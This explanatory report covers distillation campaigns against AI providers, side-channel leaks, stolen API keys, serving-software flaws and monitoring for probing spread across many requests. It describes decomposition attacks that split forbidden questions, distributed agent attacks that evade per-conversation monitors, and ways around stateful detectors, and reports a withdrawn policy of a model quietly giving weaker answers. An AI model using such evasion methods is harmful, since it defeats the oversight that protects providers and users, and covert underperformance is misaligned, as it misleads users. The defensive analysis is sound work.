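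Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which they could no longer exploit after reporting them. OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users in two days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, it later found related activity across more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

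Tom's Hardware also describes a September report in which Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing its own customers' requests on to Claude through a network of fraudulent accounts. Dividing the requests by the accounts shows how thinly these operations spread their traffic:

| Activity | Requests | Accounts or users | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies copying Claude | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 700 |
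| Moonshot relaying requests to Claude for ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 55 |
| Extraction from OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | Fewer than 4 |

Some accounts may be much busier than the average. Even so, limiting each account's traffic would do little to stop someone who copies the model by sending four requests from each of their accounts.

### What outsiders can't check

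The providers counted all these requests in their own logs. Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company "with high confidence", using network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, observations from other firms. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The February post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of them.

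They also can't tell how many of the 16 million exchanges ended up as training data, or how much the exchanges improved the copiers' models. Finding out would require the accused companies' training records, which Anthropic doesn't claim to have. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

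OpenAI said that the people it observed might not all belong to one group, and it attributed only a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for that link. OpenAI didn't say how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development work.

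The claim that distillation is the core is the hardest to check, because traffic logs show what a company took but not how much that contributed to its models. The advisory also has at least one inconsistency in its dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had come out in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions.

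### The replies and the critics

When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies had responded to Anthropic's February accusation. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. The agencies later said that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Both statements could be true, because a company can use some distilled data without basing a whole model on it.

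Some critics reject the word "theft" for distillation. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that distillation doesn't involve breaking in to download weights or source code. It argues that a distiller doesn't copy the parts of a model that copyright might protect, such as its software code, and that copyright shouldn't indirectly give developers ownership of a model's outputs. Using fraudulent accounts and breaking contracts are separate wrongs, which this argument doesn't excuse.

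Others accuse the providers of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. The magazine asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and received no reply. The objection affects how much sympathy the providers deserve, but not whether a copied model is safe.

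### Does a copy inherit the hardening?

Anthropic says copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but its February post gives no measurements. The claim is almost certainly true for classifier guards, because someone who copies a model by collecting its answers doesn't receive the guards.

It is less clear whether refusal training carries over to the student. A student learns to refuse only if its training examples contain refusals, and someone collecting solutions to coding problems has little reason to keep any. As described earlier, further training can also weaken any hardening the student already had, even when the data is harmless.

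The closest experiment tested censorship rather than jailbreak resistance. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained an American open model on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek's model scored 45 points higher for censorship when the question was sensitive in China than when it was not. The American model got better at financial reasoning but showed no similar censorship. Jailbreak resistance may also fail to carry over, because a narrow set of training questions would leave out jailbreak attempts too. The researchers work for a company that sells such models.

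Copiers can transfer restrictions when they want to. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A copier who wanted Claude's refusals could collect them too. Copiers might be more interested in resistance to distractors, because it makes answers more accurate. They would probably need to train the student model on examples with misleading passages.

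Inheritance matters less if the copier publishes the student's weights, because anyone can then remove the refusals.

### Can a copy help someone attack the original?

An attacker could use a copy to practice attacks on the original, if those attacks transfer. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained imitations of three commercial translation services. Inputs they designed using the imitations also made the real services mistranslate or leave out text. An imitation can therefore help attackers find adversarial text, although these services were much simpler than today's hardened models and had no safeguards to overcome.

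The evidence that a copy helps attackers develop jailbreaks is indirect. Attacks transfer between models that are not copies of one another, as described earlier, and a student that answers more like the original might share more of its weaknesses. But a student that hasn't learned the original's refusals is of little use for practising ways to get past them, and the attacker can't learn anything about the guards from it.

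Copying a model only to attack it would also be inefficient. AISI's automated search, described earlier, found a universal jailbreak in fewer than a million queries, compared with the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. But a company that already has a copy, or anyone who downloads one that the company has published, can practise attacks on it without having to copy the model first.

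### Withholding scores and reasoning

Providers can withhold log-probabilities, which makes it harder to calculate the model's weights. This barely hinders distillation, because the answer text is enough to train a copy. It also prevents honest customers from using log-probabilities to spot doubtful answers.

The newer defences protect the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites "early evidence" that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract that reasoning.

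*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the same reduction as a number of reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That measure would miss copiers who switched to collecting final answers, and Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects. Anthropic puts false positives below 0.1%. If that is the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake, a million harmless requests would lead to fewer than 1,000 mistaken blocks.

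OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, describes tests of the company's safeguards in which six attacking models adapted their attempts to the service's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and in the contest described earlier, people found attacks that automated search had missed.

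A reduction of this size matters more against copying than against jailbreaks, because a single jailbreak can do serious harm, while copying the model takes many successful attempts. At the tested rates, 16,000 attempts would recover about 8,600 pieces of reasoning from the older model and about 32 from the newer one.

A copier who never sees a model's hidden reasoning can still learn a lot from its answers. OpenAI trained two versions of one student model on coding and defensive security tasks. One was trained on a teacher model's exact reasoning, and the other on what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after further training, that version led only with the largest amount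 of computing tested, and the other did better with less.

Hiding the model's reasoning to prevent copying also disadvantages users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what an automated system did. He argues that the reasoning is often the first sign that a system is going wrong, so hiding it could delay someone in stopping a destructive action. A summary may still show the problem, but the customer can't check what it leaves out.

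Legitimate applications may also lose some of the model's reasoning. According to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, OpenAI's newest models tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and the API drops the later reasoning if an earlier message changes. An application that edits old messages to shorten a long conversation would also cause the API to drop reasoning.

### Checking customers

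Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because copiers used these routes most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine students, researchers and small companies therefore face more checks. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A start-up could match both descriptions on the day it launches a popular product.

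Checks on individual accounts are also less effective when a reseller can replace those accounts by the thousand. Anthropic adds usage caps and charges persistent abusers for blocked requests, which makes each new account less useful. It says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

### Altering the answers

A provider can also answer a suspected copier but make the answer less useful for training. The three agencies advise companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. Ideally, a reader would find the altered answer just as good, but a student model would learn less from it. *Protecting the Trace*, a 2026 conference paper, says that existing techniques lack a theoretical basis and need either heavy fine-tuning or access to stand-ins for the student.

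The agencies also say that the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer who is wrongly suspected is unlikely to run such tests, and might go on using the worse answers long after a professional copier has noticed the change and moved to another account. With a visible block, the customer would at least know that something is wrong.

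Anthropic faced this objection when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic wrote on page 13 of the model's documentation that it would quietly give weaker answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing leading language models. This category is broader than copying Claude's answers. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and other critics feared that academics would unknowingly measure a weakened model.

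Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Fable 5 now hands such requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it. It said an invisible one could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" because users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

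## Which attacks target the service around the model, and who must prevent them?

Some attacks on a hosted service do not affect its answers. For example, a visitor to the sports website might ask about the 38-year-old quarterback and correctly get "John Elway", while someone on the same Wi-Fi network works out the subject of the question and a thief runs up charges on the publisher's key.

Hardening can't stop either of them. In the training objective described earlier, developers adjust the weights to reduce the loss L, which measures only how bad an answer is, not how long it took, how large the encrypted packets were or who paid for it. A model that resisted every adversarial statement would be just as exposed, so the people who run the servers, connections and accounts must prevent these attacks.

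### Timing leaks from a shared cache

Before a model replies, the server computes intermediate values for every token of the prompt. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a customer's system instructions, so servers keep these values in a prompt cache and reuse them when a later prompt starts the same way. This reuse, known as a cache hit, makes the reply start sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast reply can reveal to one customer that another recently sent the same opening text.

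Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent random prompts of 5,000 tokens from one account, then prompts with the same first 95% from another. They compared the time to the first token of the reply for these matching prompts and for entirely new ones, with 250 measurements of each. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. Each test of a chat model cost less than $9.

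An attacker could use this to check a guess, such as whether a rival had sent a particular document. Discovering an unknown prompt is much harder. Gu and colleagues couldn't do it because one wrong token breaks the match, and because the cache stores every guess, which spoils repeat measurements.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three other attacks reconstructed prompts with 100% success. But Gu and colleagues note that one earlier demonstration of this kind ran without network delays and needed more than 200 measurements per token. Standard forms are a more realistic target, because an attacker who knows the form has to guess only the few words the user filled in.

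The leak occurs because the server looks up cached values by their text alone. If the server also ties each entry to the account that created it, a stranger's guess never matches. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial services now limit each cache to an organisation, workspace or account.

Keeping one shared cache saves more computation, but Sun and Xiao show that a provider can't hide cache hits by delaying the fast replies. When the server skips work on one request, every request waiting behind it also finishes earlier. On their test machine, a hit on 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can therefore time their own waiting requests instead of the delayed one.

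They measured the attack by its advantage:

`advantage = P(attacker says "cached" | cached) − P(attacker says "cached" | not cached)`

An attack's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. On one server replaying real traffic at up to half its capacity, a single attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays reduced this to 0.1 only when they averaged roughly ten times the time saved.

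The researchers ran these experiments on their own servers. The attack also needs a moment when no other customer's request arrives, which becomes rare on a machine that receives more than about ten requests a second. A busy service is therefore harder to attack this way, though it may not be during quiet hours.

Separate caches protect accounts from one another, but they don't protect people who share an account from each other. All visitors to the sports website use the publisher's account, and a reseller may serve thousands of unrelated customers through a single account. Sun and Xiao have seen resellers merge their clients' identities in this way. The provider can't keep those clients apart unless the reseller identifies which client sent each request.

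### What encrypted replies reveal

TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, hides the text of a message but not its length:

`size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant`

When a service streams its answer token by token, an eavesdropper can see the size of each piece and the time between pieces. This pattern depends on the answer, and so on the question. The eavesdropper doesn't need an account with the service, and could be an internet provider, a government or someone in the same café as the user.

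In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether the pattern of packet sizes and timings gives away a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to models from major providers. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to pick out the topic from the pattern alone.

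They also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifier could find 5 to 20% of those conversations with a projected precision of 100%, meaning no false alarms. This projection is much less certain than it sounds. If the classifier catches 20% of the target conversations and raises a false alarm on a share f of the others, then:

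`precision = 0.2 / (0.2 + 10,000 × f)`

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 50,000 would reduce precision to 50%, and 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to detect a rate that low. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,900, which would give a precision of about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The experiment still shows that topics leak, and an eavesdropper who watches one person over many conversations could combine weak signals.

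Providers can blur the pattern by adding random text to each piece, sending several tokens together or inserting fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect with a score that combines precision and recall, where 100% is perfect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Five tokens per packet | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
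| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Even small drops can matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on one unprotected service, close to the figure after padding. Its projected precision there was just 2.3% when it caught a tenth of the target conversations. This gives some support to Microsoft's (2025) view that the remaining risk on its Azure cloud is no longer practical, though Microsoft was judging its own fix.

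The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced defences by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because passive eavesdropping leaves no trace in a provider's logs.

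Later work suggests the underlying leak persists. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted encrypted conversations into six categories, such as code generation or summarising, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They used 60 prompts and ten downloaded models on their own server, so the result doesn't show whether the providers' repairs work.

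Techniques that speed up a model can add to the leak. In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them, so text that is easy to guess arrives several tokens at a time. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent with over 75% accuracy. When the output was more random, accuracy for one of the four methods tested fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing.

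Microsoft suggests that users reduce their own exposure by using a VPN, which adds another layer of encryption, or a service that doesn't stream its answers. A business can also turn streaming off for sensitive subjects, though this makes its users wait.

### Stolen keys

A thief with a stolen key can use the model at the owner's expense, sell access to it or search for jailbreaks.

The best-documented legal case began in July 2024, when Microsoft noticed that somebody was using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI service to produce illicit content (ITPro, *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*). Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December, and a court allowed it to seize a website the group used. It named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025).

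Microsoft alleges that the group collected keys that customers had exposed on public websites. Its members then built tools to bypass the service's safeguards and sold access with instructions, which buyers used to make sexual images of celebrities. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one such resale service had more than 3,500 users, a figure Microsoft did not confirm. Better hardening might have limited the images but not the theft of keys.

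Criminals have since begun to trade stolen access regularly. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an investigation by Google and its security company Mandiant. One underground service offered unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Someone supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. Thieves sometimes test a key with requests too small to set off an alert.

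A key can also become dangerous after its owner has published it. Google long told developers that keys for services such as website maps were safe to display. If someone later enabled the Gemini model in the same project, the old key also worked for Gemini, without warning. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys. They could also give access to uploaded files and cached data. Google now tries to detect and block leaked keys.

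In February 2026, a three-person company in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month on Google services was charged $82,314 for two days. Google told the company that protecting its keys was the company's responsibility, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*. Nobody has established whether the key was one of those whose function had changed.

Whatever the cause, a cap at ten times the company's usual daily spending would have held the loss to about $120. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* notes that some Google customers could limit the number of requests, while others could only set budget alerts, which send a message but don't stop the spending. An alert may also arrive too late. Shivam (2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike of nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

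A business can store keys on its own server instead of in a web page or app, restrict each key to one service and replace keys regularly. The provider can scan public code for leaked keys and offer caps that actually stop spending. However, a genuine rush of visitors during a big match could also trigger a cap and take the publisher's website offline.

### Inputs that exhaust the service or block its users

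Some hostile inputs make the model do excessive computation without making its answer wrong. Models that reason before they answer need more computation the longer they reason. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid unrelated puzzles in text that a model would retrieve while answering a question. The model solved the puzzles and still gave a suitable answer. On questions from SQuAD, the reading test described earlier, this slowed the tested models by a factor of up to 46. At that factor, an answer that normally took 500 tokens of reasoning would take 23,000.

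The visitor might notice only a delay, while the publisher pays for the extra reasoning tokens. Training against distractors wouldn't help because the answer is still correct. A provider can instead limit the reasoning allowed for each request and stop requests that run too long. Strict limits also cut off legitimate hard questions, so a business that answers only simple ones can set a much lower limit than a research service.

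Other inputs make guards block honest users' requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, created harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters that made the guard model Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of the requests containing them. The attacker needed the guard's weights to design the string and a way to insert it into the victim's software. A provider can remove the first condition by keeping its guard's weights private.

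Planted text might have a similar effect on an open-book service. If a guard checks retrieved pages, as Anthropic's classifiers do, forbidden material on a page could cause it to block an innocent question about something else on that page. Software could remove the suspect passage and try again. A stricter guard can make this kind of attack easier, so a provider should measure false positives on hostile inputs as well as on ordinary traffic.

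### Flaws in the serving software

The model server is an ordinary computer running complex software, and a programming error may let an attacker take control of it. Security researchers give each published flaw a CVE number and usually a severity score out of 10.

| Flaw | What could trigger it | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-61620 in vLLM | A hostile template | 6.5 | Fixed in late 2025 |
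| CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM | A malformed image or video in a request | 9.8 | Version 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-5760 in SGLang | A malicious model file, followed by a request to rank documents | 9.8 | Safer handling of templates |
| CVE-2026-41523 in vLLM | A malicious published model, in one operating mode | Not given here | Version 0.22.0 |

vLLM and SGLang are widely used programs for running language models. Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that the malformed image revealed where the server kept data in its memory. The attacker could combine this with an error in a media decoder to run their own code. The model could have refused every harmful request and the attack would still have worked, because the damage occurred while the server was opening the file.

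The SGLang flaw involved a template, a small file that specifies how the server arranges a conversation for the model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a template supplied with a downloaded model could contain code that the server would run. NIST's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes another way a published model could run code on a vLLM server.

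These two flaws mainly threaten businesses that download other people's models. A developer that serves only its own models has little reason to load a stranger's file, but the image flaw could affect any service that runs vLLM and accepts pictures. The severity scores measure how much damage an attack could do, not how often attackers succeed. But criminals do exploit such flaws. In one case described by Help Net Security, an attacker broke in through a flaw in LiteLLM, the connecting software mentioned earlier.

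Operators need to install updates quickly and accept model files only from sources they have checked. They can also process uploaded images on a separate machine with no access to the weights, the keys or other customers' requests, so that a flaw in the image decoder would expose much less.

### Theft of weights and stored conversations

Someone who steals the weights has white-box access and can remove the hardening, just as they could if the weights were published. Stealing them doesn't always require a technical attack. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers.

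A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a provider can make the weights slow to steal by limiting outgoing traffic. A trillion weights stored in one byte each take up a terabyte, while sending 10,000 tokens of English a second takes only about 45 kilobytes a second. If the provider limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the answers would fit easily, but copying the weights would take more than 11 days. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. They don't help against someone who can remove the limit or carry out a disk holding the weights, so a provider also has to restrict which employees can reach the weights.

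Conversation logs are smaller and easier to steal. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

A provider can encrypt its logs, limit access to them and delete them sooner. Only deletion still protects the data after a break-in, but the provider needs past requests to detect probing. It could keep the full text for a short time and a reduced record, such as account, time and classifier verdict, for longer.

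### Who controls each part

The answer depends on how the business obtains the model. The table gives the usual arrangement, although contracts differ.

| | Model bought from its developer | Model bought through a cloud platform | Model downloaded by the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer owns them; the platform usually runs them | Business, for its own copy |
| Classifier guards | Developer | Developer, sometimes with extra filters from the platform | Business |
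| Keys | Developer issues them; business protects them | Platform issues them; business protects them | Business |
| Logs | Developer, and business for its own records | Platform, business and sometimes developer | Business |
| Retention | Developer, with agreed exceptions | Set by the platform's and developer's terms | Business |
| Document store | Business | Business, often on the platform's storage | Business |

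Arrangements can differ even within one company. Anthropic's automatic retry depends on which cloud a request goes through, and its retention terms appear to depend on the model. A business therefore has to check the terms for the specific model and cloud it uses.

Normally, only the party that controls a part of the service can fix it. Whoever runs the model server must separate the caches and install updates. Whoever sends the encrypted answer to the user must disguise its size, so the publisher's own website could leak information even if the provider's connection does not. The business must protect its keys and decide who may add documents.

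Google's principle of shared responsibility follows the same logic, with Google securing the infrastructure and customers securing their keys. This is reasonable when a customer posts a secret key in public, but much less so when Google has told customers that a key is safe to publish and later lets that key access a new service. The customer couldn't have prevented a change it didn't know about, so the platform is mainly responsible for that failure.

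### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for systems built for high-risk uses. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities could cause large-scale harm, and the law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it against attacks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty directly covers theft of the model's weights.

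These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act doesn't define "adequate".

High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and certain safety equipment. Article 15 requires systems for these uses to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Distractors are inputs designed to cause mistakes. The requirement applies to the whole system, so hardening the model may not be enough.

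An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed these rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The sports website is very unlikely to count as high-risk. A company that used the same hosted model to build a tool for ranking job applicants would normally be the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to meet Article 15 even though it can't see the weights, and would need information from the model's developer to do so. Employers using the tool would have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which could conflict with a promise to store nothing.

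### What NIST and OWASP recommend

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by whether they aim to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or misuse its abilities. The taxonomy is voluntary and mostly concerns attacks on models, but it also gives advice on the surrounding software. It recommends scanning model files for flaws and storing weights in formats that can't contain executable code. Because no known defence stops every planted instruction, it also suggests designing applications to assume that some will succeed.

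OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, gives more practical advice in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. Its entry on "unbounded consumption" covers both excessive computation and runaway bills, and recommends rate limits, timeouts, caps on input size and monitoring for unusual use. For software supply chains, OWASP advises keeping an inventory of components and verifying where models came from. It also recommends access controls inside the document store, so that a search returns only passages the user is allowed to read.

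OWASP also warns against putting passwords or keys in system instructions. A model may reveal its instructions in response to the right prompt, and hardening makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the publisher keeps its key on the server and out of the text given to the model, no jailbreak prompt can make the model reveal it.

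## How can a provider recognise probing spread over many requests?

A classifier guard usually judges one exchange at a time. This works for openly harmful requests but not for probing, where most requests fail or look harmless and the attack is visible only across the series. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used software to split their work against 30 targets into small tasks that looked like routine security checks. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026).

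### Why most single flags are wrong

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its guard catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

`correct flags = 0.95 × 100 = 95`

`false flags = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000`

`share of flags that are correct = 95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.9%`

More than 99 in 100 flags are mistakes, because harmless requests outnumber hostile ones by about 100,000 to one. If each flag took two minutes to review, one day's flags would take 42 people eight hours. With a tenth of the false-positive rate, about 91% of a guard's flags would still be mistakes.

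Counting flags per account works much better. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each. If false flags fall at random, about 9,500 innocent accounts get at least one on a given day, but only about 15 get three or more. Across the whole service, an innocent account gets five or more in a day only about once in five months. A prober who sends ten hostile requests from one account typically gets nine or ten flags in a day.

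False flags aren't entirely random, though. A toxicologist's questions may trigger the guard every day. Large customers also collect flags through volume alone. If the sports publisher's website sends 100,000 requests a day, it can expect about 100 false flags. A provider therefore has to compare an account's flags with its traffic and its line of work. But if the 100 hostile requests come from 100 different accounts, each account gets at most one flag and doesn't stand out among the 9,500 innocent ones.

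An automated search for a jailbreak is easier to notice. AISI's program, described earlier, finds a guard's boundary by repeatedly crossing it. The conference abstract *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* notes that the program sets off a relatively large number of flags, although its individual requests are hard to defend against. AISI therefore recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

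### Comparing requests with earlier ones

Flag counts don't help when the guard has nothing to flag. Someone testing distractors asks only about quarterbacks, which no guard against dangerous chemistry will notice. Stateful detection can catch this kind of probing because it judges each request together with earlier or related ones. It usually takes four steps:

1. Software turns the request into an embedding, the list of numbers that document search also uses.
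2. It compares the embedding with those of stored requests.
3. It counts how many stored requests are nearly the same, how many of those the guard flagged and which accounts sent them.
4. If the counts pass a threshold, the provider slows, reviews or blocks the account.

A simple version of the third step averages a new request's distances to the k most similar stored requests and reports a likely attack if the average is below a threshold. Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 0.10. The tester's newest passage about Jeff Dean has distances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 from three earlier versions, so the average is 0.03 and the software reports it. A question unlike any stored request might average 0.50 and pass.

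Honest customers send near-duplicates too. The publisher's software attaches the same instructions to every question, and after a big match thousands of visitors may ask the same thing. Near-duplicates of a request the service has already refused are more suspicious. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls high similarity among rejected prompts a strong indicator of an iterative jailbreak attempt. But people often reword innocent questions that were blocked, so the provider still needs to look at what they were asking.

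### Origins in image recognition

The method comes from work on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. To make such a program misread a photograph, an attacker can send many slightly altered copies and watch the answers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) trained a model to recognise such runs of similar images, and it easily detected the leading attacks of the time. They also described query blinding, a general way to attack this kind of defence.

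*Blacklight* (2020), a proposed successor, found a further weakness in the earlier detector, which cleared its memory after every detection because comparing images took so much computation. It therefore caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could exploit this. In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues reported that attackers could still evade stateful defences. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that an attacker may keep the important region of a picture and change everything else. With text, an attacker can likewise keep the meaning of a request and change its wording.

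### Tests on language models

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested detectors against decomposition attacks, which split a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of their forbidden multiple-choice biology questions when they asked directly. When they split up the questions and had a weaker model combine the replies, 50.6% of the answers were correct.

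The detectors were scored by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on single jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of a split-up question. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its score on the pieces to 0.76.

The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained guard. They kept the most suspicious prompts rather than the most recent because an attacker can push earlier prompts off a list of recent ones by sending harmless filler. Filler still increased false positives for every detector they tested. The method also assumes that the provider knows which requests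 come from the same person.

Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2026. They built an attack in which one model divides a hacking exercise among agents on separate accounts, where each agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

Their new monitor gives every request a suspicion score, then places it in a cluster with similar requests from all accounts. It compares the request with the centre of each cluster, which is much faster than comparing it with every stored conversation. When a request looks suspicious on its own, or a cluster has gathered enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it. About 99% of requests had almost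 no extra delay.

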